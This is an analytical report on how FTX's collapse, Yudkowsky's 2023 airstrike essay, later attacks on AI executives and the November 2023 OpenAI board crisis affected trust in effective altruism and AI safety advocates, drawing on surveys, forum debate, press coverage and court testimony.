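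Part of the disagreement was about the scale. Another reader argued that such surveys only ever give averages between about 7 and 9.5, because people whose satisfaction is 3 out of 10 leave and stop answering. Half a point is a lot when the effective range is two and a half points.

The drop in satisfaction looks fairly modest or larger depending on how it is measured. In the movement's 2024 survey, individual scores had a standard deviation of 1.73 points. If they varied by a similar amount in 2022, a drop of 0.54 points is about a third of a standard deviation, enough to move a typical member from the middle of the earlier distribution to roughly the 38th percentile. The analyst who broke down the 951 pairs of ratings instead looked at how consistently people had moved in one direction. Adding the 43% whose scores fell to half of the 53% whose scores did not change gives about 69%, an estimate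 of how many would say they had been happier before FTX if they had to choose. With no effect, it would be 50%. This method gives an effect of about 0.7 standard deviations, because hardly anyone's satisfaction went up.

People also disagreed about what counted as normal. An employee of 80,000 Hours noted that several measures had only returned to their levels of 2021 or early 2022, and interpreted this as a return to ordinary growth after an unusual boom. The movement's forum is the best test of this. In October 2022 it had 143% more logged-in users than a year earlier, a growth rate that could not have lasted. By August 2023 it had about the same number as in August 2022. Growth that was slowing on its own would usually take a year or two to fade, but the forum's growth stopped almost as soon as FTX failed. At the same time, ChatGPT was making AI risk front-page news, which might have been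 expected to bring newcomers.

The alarmed readers had the better case about members. A community that relies on trust can't treat a one-third loss of confidence in its leaders as minor, even if average satisfaction remains above 7. But some of the lost trust may not have been worth keeping. One commenter did not want the old attitude back, saying that it had bordered on hero worship and that members should have been asking their leaders harder questions all along.

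### People outside the movement

Outside effective altruism, researchers found little evidence of any effect. Rethink Priorities interviewed US university students between November 2022 and February 2023. Of the 233 who had come across the movement, only 13, or 5.6%, mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried. In May 2023 the Centre for Effective Altruism asked the organisers of university groups how worried they were about their reputation on campus, and the average answer was 3.8 out of 10. Two organisers mentioned FTX, and both said they had seen no impact from it.

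The student survey is weaker evidence than it seems. Students were asked what effective altruism meant and where they had first heard of it. A student who had learned about the movement from a friend in 2021 and thought less of it after the fraud could answer both questions truthfully without mentioning FTX. One reader of the results suggested asking directly whether people had any concerns or negative opinions about the movement, which would have been a better test.

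Surveys of the general public before and after the collapse had similar results. In February and March 2023, about 99% of the Americans who knew of effective altruism did not mention FTX, and their opinion of the movement had if anything improved. Those who knew of both had a much lower opinion of the movement, by about 1.5 standard deviations. That estimate is very uncertain because there were so few of them.

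Larger polls later repeated this finding. In *Pulse 2024*, the first of the Pulse surveys, nine people referred to FTX when they explained what effective altruism was, and all nine viewed the movement negatively. The survey counted any mention of the link with FTX as enough to pass its stricter test of awareness, so people who knew of the movement only through that link entered the small group of informed respondents and lowered its average opinion. In that group, 51% were positive and 38% negative. The nine made up more than half of the negative respondents, and leaving them out would reduce the negative share to around a fifth.

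In early 2025 Rethink Priorities found that informed respondents who had heard of FTX gave the movement an average rating of 4.4, compared with 5.6 among those who had not. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is only a correlation. People who remember a bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange probably follow business and technology news, where they would have seen other criticism of effective altruists. Some may have already disliked the movement and remembered FTX because it confirmed their view. The gap is consistent with a real effect on people who make the connection, but it does not show how large that effect is.

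Few people knew enough to connect FTX with effective altruism. In the same poll, 16% of US adults said they had heard of FTX and 20% of Bankman-Fried, compared with the 1 to 2% who knew what effective altruism was. Members who stopped saying "EA" in public were often hiding a name that most listeners would not have recognised.

Effective altruism's homepage received almost twice as many visits in November 2022 as in October, even though publicity for MacAskill's book had already raised October's number. But fewer people went on to the page that introduces the movement's ideas, and by mid-2023 that page's traffic was the lowest since 2017, although the decline may have begun before FTX failed. In early 2022, only one of the 19 search terms that Google most closely associated with "effective altruism" was clearly hostile. By the summer of 2023 there were eight, including "effective altruism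 cult", and four of them concerned FTX directly.

No survey looked separately at the outsiders who matter most to AI safety, including machine learning researchers, technology workers in the San Francisco area and government officials. These groups are far likelier than the average American to have heard of both effective altruism and FTX. The 2023 summary includes second-hand reports that people in policy were unusually alarmed. It calls these reports plausible, but one author suspected that effective altruists in policy jobs overestimated how much their colleagues cared, and nobody had the data to settle the question.

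### The first weeks and the following year

Members reacted within weeks. The researchers used 7 November 2022, when the price of FTX's own token collapsed, to separate "before" from "after", and the extra survey had closed by 1 January. Satisfaction fell by 0.54 points in those eight weeks and by about another 0.22 over the next year. The two figures come from different comparisons, so they do not add up exactly, but they suggest that roughly 70% of the decline had happened by the end of 2022. The number of December donors had also fallen short by then.

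Donor numbers took longer to reach their low point. EA Funds had about 10% fewer donors at the start of 2023 than a year earlier, and about 20% fewer by September, when the monthly number was the lowest since November 2020. Many people presumably review their giving only once a year, so someone who lost trust might not stop donating until months later.

Satisfaction may also have been lower at some point in 2023 than either survey recorded. Daily answers to the 2022 survey fell more steeply some weeks after the collapse than immediately after it, which fits the researchers' suggestion that the low point came later. One member said in March 2023 that a survey taken then would have looked significantly worse.

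The public lost interest much sooner than members did. Searches for "effective altruism" rose sharply when FTX went bankrupt and had returned to their early 2022 level by March 2023. Members learned within days that Bankman-Fried's business was probably fraudulent, but what their own leaders had known about him remained unclear for months, and each new allegation gave members a reason to reconsider their trust.

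## What followed the call to enforce compute limits by airstrike?

Effective altruists were still arguing about FTX when TIME published Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay on 29 March 2023. Unlike Bankman-Fried, who had concealed a fraud, Yudkowsky stated his opinion openly, so anyone who trusted him less afterwards did so because of that opinion or the way he expressed it.

No known survey measured trust in Yudkowsky, or in the AI safety community, just before and just after the essay. The evidence is therefore what people said and wrote, much of it on internet forums. It shows which objections people raised, but not how many readers shared them.

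### What Yudkowsky proposed

An open letter had proposed a six-month pause covering systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model. Yudkowsky considered the pause too weak and wanted permanent compute limits instead. Governments would shut down the largest clusters of chips and cap the computing power used in any training run, lowering the cap over the years because better methods let developers do more with the same hardware. They would also track every chip sold and make international agreements to stop the work from moving abroad.

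Yudkowsky proposed the airstrike for a case where a country outside the agreement built a large cluster. He wrote that other countries should then fear a war less than letting the ban fail. He also wanted diplomats to say explicitly that preventing extinction by AI mattered more than preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that allied nuclear powers would "run some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the risk from large training runs.

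Some readers concluded that Yudkowsky wanted to use nuclear weapons. Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* reported that he wanted the world to "threaten to nuke countries" that continued the research, though he had not written that. On 31 March he explained that the nuclear risk he meant was that a country might retaliate after the allies bombed its data centre with conventional weapons. He still supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first. In his view, it was safer to announce in advance what would trigger an attack, because uncertainty about this had helped start both world wars.

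Other readers accused him of calling for violence. He replied on 30 March that every law ultimately depends on force, and that he had been honest about what enforcing a treaty might involve. But he distinguished lawful from unlawful force. He thought restrictive housing rules were wrong, for example, but did not endorse shooting the city councillor who enforced them. The essay did not encourage private citizens to attack anyone.

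The correction about nuclear weapons was accurate, but it did not reassure everyone who was alarmed. One critic on a rationalist forum accepted that Yudkowsky had not called for a nuclear first strike, but thought it odd to dwell on whether nuclear missiles were launched in the first attack or in the response, since millions of people might die either way.

### How other treaties are enforced

Yudkowsky's defenders compared his proposal to the way governments treat nuclear and biological weapons. They argued that if a country began making a lethal virus despite the ban on biological weapons, other countries might well eventually use force, whether or not that country had signed the ban. They also expected that a small country facing a united alliance would give in to diplomacy or sanctions long before any airstrike.

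The comparison with existing weapons treaties is weaker than it looks. Under the general law of treaties, an agreement binds only countries that have consented to it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does not authorise its members to bomb other countries. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined it, and all three acquired nuclear weapons without treaty members bombing their reactors. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention who suspect a violation can complain to the UN Security Council.

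Yudkowsky conceded that it would be "extraordinary" for an alliance to threaten a country outside its treaty, but he cited Israel's 1981 airstrike on Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor. A forum member added Israel's 2007 strike on a suspected reactor in Syria and pointed out that neither attack had led to a wider war. However, Israel had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, though Iraq and Syria both had. Israel acted alone, no treaty authorised the strikes, and the Security Council condemned the 1981 attack. Neither Iraq nor Syria could retaliate with nuclear weapons, so these cases are weak evidence of what would happen if someone bombed a data centre in Russia or China.

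The one legal route to using force against a country that rejects an AI treaty is through the UN Security Council, which can authorise military action against a threat to international peace, whatever other agreements the country has signed. But China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each veto such a decision, so this route would not work against some of the countries most able to build advanced AI.

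Another critic asked readers to suppose that China gave the United States six months to dismantle OpenAI and threatened to bomb data centres in Silicon Valley if it refused. He put the chance that the US would comply at under 1%, and thought it more likely to hide its data centres and speed up its research. If it did comply, China could make another demand, and other countries might try the same tactic. Yudkowsky was proposing enforcement by a coalition rather than a single country, but a nuclear power outside the coalition would have much the same reasons to refuse.

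None of this shows that the policy would be wrong if Yudkowsky were right about AI. Suppose that destroying a data centre would halve the risk of extinction but bring a 20% chance of nuclear war. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 99% would expect the strike to reduce it by about 50 percentage points, while someone who puts it at 10% would expect a reduction of only 5 points and find the strike much harder to justify. Forum members who considered the proposal insane mostly had lower estimates than Yudkowsky's. Others replied that even a 15% risk of extinction should frighten people far more than nuclear war does. Forum members also disagreed about how likely a war was and how much a strike would achieve.

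### The White House and the press

The essay came up at a White House press briefing within a day. On 30 March a reporter asked the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, whether the government would regulate AI as the open letter demanded. According to the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), he then quoted an expert from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who said that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die", and asked whether she agreed that this did not sound good. Jean-Pierre and others in the room laughed, and she remarked on his delivery.

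"It sounds crazy. But is it?" the reporter asked. She replied that the government had a comprehensive process in place and had published a blueprint for AI rights the previous October. Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* identified the reporter as Peter Doocy and the expert as Yudkowsky. Some people in the AI safety community compared the scene to *Don't Look Up*, a film in which officials and television presenters joke about an approaching comet.

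The laughter is poor evidence of distrust. Doocy had quoted the prediction of extinction rather than the airstrike proposal, and Jean-Pierre seemed to be laughing at how he asked the question. When asked next whether President Biden worried that AI could become self-aware, she said the government was taking the subject very seriously. She neither endorsed nor criticised Yudkowsky.

Business Insider led with Yudkowsky's demand to "shut it all down" and introduced him as a researcher who had warned about AI since the early 2000s, while Vice put nuclear war in its headline. Some of Vice's criticism did not depend on misreading him, including its point that China or the US would treat an airstrike on its territory as an act of war. Its writers also thought he was neglecting harms AI was already causing, such as wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors.

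The essay was also useful to people who already disliked the AI safety community. Mike Solana, who runs the technology publication Pirate Wires, attacked it in *Bomb the Data Centers (Smart People Agree)*, and opponents of AI regulation later quoted it in their campaigns.

Public concern about AI remained high. In a poll from around that time, 46% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that AI could end human life on Earth. In June, Meyer (2023) wrote in *The A.I. safety debate isn't just polarized* that recent polls showed a "vast majority" seeing an existential threat. He considered this view extreme and attributed it to repeated warnings from famous people. The 46% figure suggests that "vast majority" was too strong, though results varied with the question asked. These polls measured belief in the risk, and people could share Yudkowsky's fear without trusting him or having heard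 of him.

### AI developers and safety advocates

At least one AI developer was angrier about how the essay described his profession than about its airstrike proposal. Yudkowsky had written that many researchers expected a catastrophe but kept working because others would continue if they stopped. "We are not the monsters that Yudkowsky makes us out to be," the developer replied on the Effective Altruism Forum. He said people in his field did not believe these predictions and worked on AI because they expected it to benefit humanity.

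Another member answered that AI researchers in surveys often put the chance of extinction or a similar disaster at a few per cent, and that gambling with everyone's life at 5% was not much better than doing so at 50%. That may be a fair moral argument, but it was unlikely to reassure someone who had just objected to being called a monster. Many safety researchers hope to influence AI companies from within, so they have reason to worry about offending the engineers there.

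Safety advocates disagreed about whether the essay would help. One predicted that it would fail and damage their credibility with people who took alignment seriously but still wanted to use AI. The same person became more hopeful as the essay spread, because Amazon founder Jeff Bezos had just started following Yudkowsky on Twitter and powerful people might now put more money into alignment research.

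Another forum member showed the essay to four friends who did not work on AI or belong to the effective altruism movement. One found it hard to see why an AI would want to kill everyone, but thought it made sense to slow down drastically if experts considered that possible. Another agreed that powerful, poorly understood and fast-moving technology was dangerous, but found the essay overwrought. Four friends are not a representative sample, but their reactions show that some newcomers could dislike the tone and still accept part of the argument.

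FTX also influenced the discussion. Critics inside the movement had spent months urging one another not to do ethically dubious things for the sake of a good outcome, and some thought that threatening to bomb a country that had signed no agreement was an example of this. Few of them questioned Yudkowsky's honesty, but they worried about what people might do if they trusted his calculations.

A few members said the essay had changed their opinion of Yudkowsky. One, who was still concerned about AI, called it the point when he began to worry about Yudkowsky's judgement. He thought Yudkowsky was overconfident and could not discuss the subject without polarising people. He also accused Yudkowsky of calling for nuclear strikes on AI centres, but withdrew that accusation after rereading the essay and kept the rest of his criticism. Another member had lost confidence in Yudkowsky years earlier over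 a Facebook post, and the essay confirmed his opinion.

These people distinguished Yudkowsky from the cause, as many effective altruists had distinguished their leaders from their principles after FTX. Some staff in AI policy feared that officials would not make that distinction. According to one person who had argued with them, they considered Yudkowsky's mention of military force among the worst things anyone had done for AI policy, and pointed to opponents mocking it on Twitter. The staff knew officials better than most forum members did, but mockery from opponents does not show that any official stopped listening.

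### The same kind of threat from different people

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper published in March 2025 by three better-connected authors, also discussed attacks on data centres. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI systems. Their paper describes "mutual assured AI malfunction", a form of deterrence modelled on nuclear mutual assured destruction.

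The paper starts with what a country would do if it thought a rival was close to building an AI far more capable than people. The rival might use the AI to dominate everyone else, or might lose control of it and put everyone at risk. The threatened country would have a strong motive to sabotage the project first. It could begin with spying and covert interference, move on to cyberattacks, and finally bomb the data centres. Because each country would expect the others to do this, none could safely race for dominance. The paper argues that the leading AI powers are already in this position.

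| | TIME essay (2023) | *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| **Purpose** | To stop large training runs everywhere | To deter any country from seeking dominance through AI |
| **Who would attack** | An alliance enforcing a ban | Rival countries protecting themselves |
| **Authors** | The founder of a small research institute | A safety researcher and two prominent technology executives |
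| **Wording** | An emotional appeal to the general public | A strategy paper describing gradual escalation |
| **Main criticisms** | Reckless, alarmist and likely to start a war | Difficult to carry out and likely to escalate |

The paper had many critics, but they mostly treated its proposal as a strategy that might not work. They asked, for instance, how a country would know that its rival was close enough to justify an attack.

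Schmidt and Wang probably account for some of the difference, because defence officials already knew them. The proposals also had different purposes. Yudkowsky wanted to close most of the industry's largest projects, including American ones, while Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang wanted the United States to keep competing in AI, so technology companies had much less reason to attack them. Force alone cannot explain the difference, because both documents include it, and membership of the AI safety community cannot explain it either, because Hendrycks also belongs to that community.

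In a forum discussion about striking data centres, someone who worked in Washington policy could not understand why people considered Yudkowsky's remark a gaffe. In Washington, they said, the gaffe would be to call something a major threat to national security and then rule out military force. Another participant replied that Yudkowsky could have made a better case to such readers. In this participant's view, he had not explained how countries would reach an agreement, how they would detect a hidden project, or what they would try before an airstrike. He had also assumed that a short argument would convince officials who wanted evidence or expert opinion.

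Nobody can isolate a single cause from only two documents that differ in so many ways. They appeared two years apart, and by 2025 people discussed AI as a matter of national security much more often. But the Washington reader's reaction suggests that the intended audience mattered at least as much as the authors' reputations. Defence specialists discuss military strikes as part of their job. Yudkowsky was writing for TIME's readers, who don't, and he presented them with an airstrike and a possible nuclear war in a few sentences, with little about the steps in between.

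Data centres were attacked in March 2026, though for other reasons. X-Risk Daily's *Iran Strikes AWS Data Centres, Establishing Cloud Infrastructure as Legitimate Military Target* (2026) reported that Iranian drones had struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates on 1 March, and that an attack had also hit a commercial data centre in Bahrain. This automatically generated newsletter listed the story under "Transformative AI", but the story has little to do with Yudkowsky's proposal, since Iran was fighting a war rather than enforcing a limit on AI training.

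### Yudkowsky's later standing

Yudkowsky's public career continued after the essay. In September 2025 he and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which again called for an international ban backed by force if necessary. It became a New York Times bestseller. Reviewers disagreed sharply about it, but Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, and Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led the Pentagon's AI centre, endorsed it. Shanahan remained sceptical that AI would cause extinction but thought the argument deserved attention.

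The airstrike proposal evidently did not stop Bernie Sanders, a senator with a national following, from filming an interview with Yudkowsky in March 2026. The interview does not show that most politicians trusted Yudkowsky, or that Sanders agreed with him about the use of force. The interview and the success of Yudkowsky's book also cannot show how many supporters he lost, because people who stopped taking him seriously in 2023 would be unlikely to buy his book or invite him to an interview.

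One participant in the forum discussion about data centres worried in 2023 that the essay would make AI safety as a whole look bad. He later thought this mattered much less, because concern about AI had spread to many groups with their own reputations. Hendrycks could disagree with Yudkowsky in public, and neither had to defend the other's views. This is one person's impression, but it fits how Hendrycks' own paper was received.

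### Violence and the question of blame

In 2023 people on both sides had worried that the argument over airstrikes would lead to real attacks. One forum member predicted that extreme claims about extinction would cause terrorism against chip clusters or people who worked on AI. Solana warned that AI safety advocates would get someone killed, but also suggested that they could not believe their own predictions, because believers would already have turned to violence. Yudkowsky wrote that his critics might encourage actual terrorism by describing a treaty as violence.

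Three years later, on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California alleges that he had travelled to the city to kill the chief executive of a major AI company (*Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company*, 2026). The criminal complaint alleges that he attacked two neighbouring houses with the same owner and then tried to set fire to the company's headquarters (U.S. Department of Justice, 2026). Local News Matters reported that he also faces state charges, including attempted murder and arson.

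There is evidence that the man accused of firebombing Sam Altman's home feared extinction. The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) quoted from his essay "A Eulogy for Man" and described his posts on a chat server belonging to PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development. In December he wrote there that it was "close to midnight" and that people needed to act. A moderator told him that he would be banned if he called for violence. According to Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026), PauseAI said he had posted about 34 messages over some two years and that none explicitly called for violence, though it had flagged one as "ambiguous".

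PauseAI still had to answer questions about him, as did a separate group called Stop AI, which had taken direct action against OpenAI in 2025. Both condemned the attack and told reporters that he had never been a member, according to Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026). The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the open letter in 2023, also condemned the attack.

Others blamed the AI companies. The blog post *It's going to get ugly on the AI front* (2026) quotes a writer who argued that AI executives had spent a decade warning that their technology might cause human extinction. He thought that using force to stop them would be a rational response for someone who took those warnings literally, so the executives should not blame Yudkowsky or safety researchers.

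Both accusations go further than the evidence. The suspect's fear of extinction and his messages on a campaign group's server do not show that any particular essay or speaker led him to act. Executives and activists had issued similar warnings, and a great many people had read them without attacking anyone. He has pleaded not guilty. In July a judge set a date for a preliminary hearing, and details about his mental health emerged in court (ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026)).

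Other threats that spring had less to do with extinction. *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026) described a man who slipped into Anthropic's lobby five days after the attack on Altman's home and told a guard that one of the company's executives was "going to be killed". He said he needed to warn someone, and left without violence or an arrest. Another man, who had applied for a job at Anthropic under a false name, allegedly threatened to skin employees' children over what he said was a theft.

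## Why did OpenAI's board lose its standing within five days?

OpenAI's directors had direct power over a leading AI company, whereas Yudkowsky had to appeal to governments to close data centres. But when the directors dismissed the chief executive, nearly every employee called on them to resign.

### The board's legal power

OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit in 2015, but training large models soon cost more than they could raise from donors. In 2019 they added a for-profit company that could take investors' money. The nonprofit's board stayed in charge because the nonprofit wholly owned a management company that controlled the for-profit business, as TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* describes. Microsoft invested billions of dollars in that business but had no seat on the board. OpenAI warned investors that they could lose everything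 and should view their investment "in the spirit of a donation", according to Understanding AI's *Firing Sam Altman hasn't worked out for OpenAI's board*.

Shareholders can vote out the directors of an ordinary company, but a nonprofit has no owners, as David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, told a jury in 2026. He said that choosing and judging the chief executive is one of a nonprofit board's main duties, and that the board may dismiss one who is not advancing the mission (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Microsoft and the staff therefore could not overrule OpenAI's directors and could only threaten to withdraw their money or their labour.

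After several directors left in 2023, OpenAI's board had six members. Three worked at the company: chief executive Sam Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora. Sutskever had thought about replacing Altman for at least a year, but it was not feasible while most of the board was friendly with Altman. After the departures, Sutskever and the three independent directors held four of the six votes. Adding two directors loyal to Altman would have denied them a majority.

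The independent directors asked Sutskever for evidence, and he sent them a 52-page memo. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, the memo began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against one another. Most or all of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever sent it as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He didn't tell Altman or Brockman because he thought Altman would find a way to stop the discussions. This secrecy let the four directors act, but it also meant that hardly anyone else had heard their case when they needed support.

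### Friday to Tuesday

In a statement on Friday 17 November, OpenAI accused Altman of not being "consistently candid" with the directors but gave no examples. It named Murati as interim chief executive and predicted a "seamless transition". The directors also removed Brockman as chairman and expected him to stay at the company, but he resigned in protest. McCauley later testified that she and other directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to tell them there had been an "evil coup".

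Staff wanted to know what Altman had done, and Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* reports several answers they received over the weekend. Sutskever suggested at a staff meeting that the board had acted to ensure OpenAI built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities, for everyone's benefit. Some employees took this to mean that Altman had been moving too fast. On Saturday Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff that the decision had nothing to do with malfeasance or with the company's finances, safety or security. He called it a "breakdown in communication".

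Executives warned the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied that the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission, and Sutskever remembered her putting it even more directly. She had a point in principle, because the nonprofit existed to make AGI beneficial, not to preserve a company. But she was speaking to people whose jobs were at stake, and employees soon quoted the remark against the board.

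Murati tried to bring Altman back, and on Sunday the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch. Shear wrote that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety and that its reasoning was "completely different", but he did not say what that reasoning was.

On Monday 20 November, Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team there (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023). Employees then published their letter, calling the directors "incapable of overseeing OpenAI" (quoted in InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*). They said they might leave for Microsoft, which had promised a job to every OpenAI employee, unless the whole board resigned and reinstated the two men. Surprisingly, Sutskever also signed, as Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit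 unless the board leaves* noted. He wrote publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions and had never meant to harm the company.

The letter had about 500 signatures at first. By the end of the day, 747 of OpenAI's 770 staff (97%) had signed it, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Three directors were still holding out.

The directors gave in late on Tuesday. Altman returned under a new board of Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce; Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary; and D'Angelo, the only one of the four directors behind the dismissal to keep his seat. In messages to staff the following week, Taylor announced that Microsoft would have a non-voting observer on the board, and Altman wrote that OpenAI had not lost a single employee or customer.

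### Why people saw a safety coup

Many outsiders decided within days that people worried about AI had tried to stop OpenAI, and they had some grounds for thinking so. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, the effective altruist foundation, and had taken over the board seat of one of its executives, Holden Karnofsky. Her employer at Georgetown had started with a $55 million grant from the foundation. McCauley was on the board of Effective Ventures, a charity that supports effective altruist projects. Reporters had learned that Sutskever was increasingly anxious about AGI, and OpenAI had just held a conference to promote new products. Understanding AI assumed that the four directors "believed they were protecting humanity from future attacks by superhuman AI".

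The directors had not said that they dismissed Altman over safety, and both Lightcap and Shear had denied it. But Lightcap was not on the board and Shear had only just arrived, so their denials carried less weight than a plain account from the directors would have. The safety explanation also persisted after the crisis. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, a law journal article (Fan and Nguyen, 2025), still connected the dismissal with concerns over AI safety.

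Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, was among the angriest critics. He wrote that if this was "some EA, decel, AI safety coup", the board had destroyed $80 billion of value and investors would sue. ("EA" stands for effective altruism, and "decel" is slang for someone who wants to slow technology down.) Roberts (2023) quoted him in *OpenAI’s crackup is another black eye for effective altruism* and compared the affair with FTX, though he acknowledged that the two were very different. Roberts expected the affair to make effective altruism even less popular.

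Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major donor to AI safety, drew a different lesson from Armstrong, who blamed the people on the board. Tallinn told the news site Semafor that the crisis had shown how fragile voluntary governance schemes inspired by effective altruism were, and that the world should not rely on them. He blamed the arrangement, under which a company had promised to let a few directors restrain it. Someone who agreed with him might want laws that a staff revolt could not overturn, whereas someone who agreed with Armstrong would keep effective altruists off company boards.

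Armstrong was wrong about the money, since OpenAI kept its staff and investors valued it at $852 billion by May 2026. The damage to other people's reputations was more plausible. Platformer wrote that the affair had made people in AI safety look like "laughingstocks", even though hardly any of them had known about the dismissal in advance. Effective altruists seem to have been less troubled, since few of those surveyed that winter cited it as a major reason for dissatisfaction.

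### Four explanations for the collapse

The board may have lost its standing simply by dismissing Altman. He was popular with his staff, and the directors removed him without warning, a year after ChatGPT had made OpenAI famous. Platformer argued that they could never have won a fight with him, even if they had explained themselves well. They do not seem to have expected a fight. Sutskever testified that he had not thought employees would "feel strongly either way".

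Murati's behaviour supports this explanation. She had provided much of the evidence against Altman, so she knew the case better than almost anyone at the company, and she still wanted him back. She wanted this because OpenAI had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). If she could believe that Altman was sometimes deceptive and still prefer his return to the company's collapse, many of her colleagues might have made the same choice after reading the memo.

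But Murati had also pressed the directors for a fuller justification, without getting one. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, asked them which incidents lay behind the phrase "not consistently candid". He felt entitled to an answer because Microsoft had invested in OpenAI, but he did not get one either. He told the jury in 2026 that the phrase "just didn't sort of suffice" and that the affair had been "amateur city", according to Slashdot's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Testifies In OpenAI Trial*. Employees complained in their letter that the board had given them no written evidence despite many requests.

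The directors had a 52-page memo of evidence against Altman. Publishing it would probably have exposed Murati as the source, just after they had put her in charge. It might also have failed to convince people, because Sutskever had not checked her accounts with the others involved. Whatever their reasons, the directors stayed silent and left Altman's allies to explain the firing. Once Lightcap had ruled out fraud and safety as reasons, the board was asking staff to risk the company over what sounded like poor communication.

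Employees also had a financial reason to sign. In autumn 2023 OpenAI was arranging for investors to buy some of their shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale in doubt. Microsoft's offer then made it much safer to threaten to leave. According to Courthouse News, Nadella testified that he made the offer to reassure Microsoft's customers and to keep Altman and Brockman from starting a rival company or joining Google or Elon Musk.

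The signatures cannot show how many people were thinking of their shares, because employees who admired Altman and employees protecting their savings would have signed the same letter. Sutskever said under oath that he had not been worried about losing his own stake. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, told the jury that she had backed Altman's return only because she feared that everyone would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. This part of her testimony comes from SarkariForms, which seems to have republished another outlet's report, but her reasoning is close to Murati's. The 97% who signed wanted the company to survive under Altman, and some of them may have trusted him no more than the board did. It would also have been awkward to refuse once most of their colleagues had signed.

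Money helps explain why the employees had power, but it is a weaker explanation for their opinions. OpenAI was spending far more than it earned and needed both investors and researchers. The independent directors held no shares, so their decision put other people's wealth at risk but not their own.

The directors' links with effective altruism probably mattered least inside the company. Employees accused them of lacking "competence, judgement and care for our mission and employees", and did not mention the movement. The makeup of the new board suggests more strongly that the links mattered. Toner and McCauley, who had ties to effective altruism, had to leave, while D'Angelo, who was not known for any, stayed. However, Sutskever also lost his seat, and the two sides may have kept D'Angelo simply for continuity.

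Anthropic, a competitor founded by former OpenAI researchers, made these links look worse. In October 2023 Toner had co-written a paper that compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic, which Sutskever considered close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director. On the weekend after the dismissal, the board discussed a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever testified that he was very unhappy with the idea and that Toner seemed the most supportive. Marketing AI Institute reported that she publicly disputed this, saying that she had not arranged the call with Anthropic and that the other directors had not favoured a merger. The talks were brief and produced no deal. In 2025 one of OpenAI's lawyers questioned Sutskever about the jobs and marriages that connected Open Philanthropy with Anthropic. The company evidently thought the connection might help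 its case, but this is weak evidence of what employees were thinking in November 2023.

Of the four causes, the directors' failure to explain their decision probably lost them the most support, and the shares and Microsoft's offer turned that loss into a defeat. Murati's example suggests they might have lost even if the memo had been public, but it is hard to believe the staff would still have split 747 to 23. Effective altruism mattered more to how outsiders later explained the affair than to the outcome.

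### The law firm and Toner's account

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale in December 2023 to review what had happened. It conducted dozens of interviews and went through more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings, which partly supported each side.

WilmerHale found that the directors' original statement had accurately described their decision and reasons. They removed Altman because they had lost trust in him, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. WilmerHale concluded that they had acted within their rights, but hastily, without conducting a full inquiry, warning the people most affected or letting Altman respond. It also found that his conduct "did not mandate removal". The new board expressed full confidence in him and reinstated him as a director.

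OpenAI did not publish the full report, according to OODAloop (2024), so outsiders could not judge whether Altman's conduct had been trivial or nearly bad enough to require dismissal. Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the review, had joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back. Sutskever later said he knew of no reason to doubt their independence. Taylor also told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith. Employees had written much more harshly about the board four months earlier.

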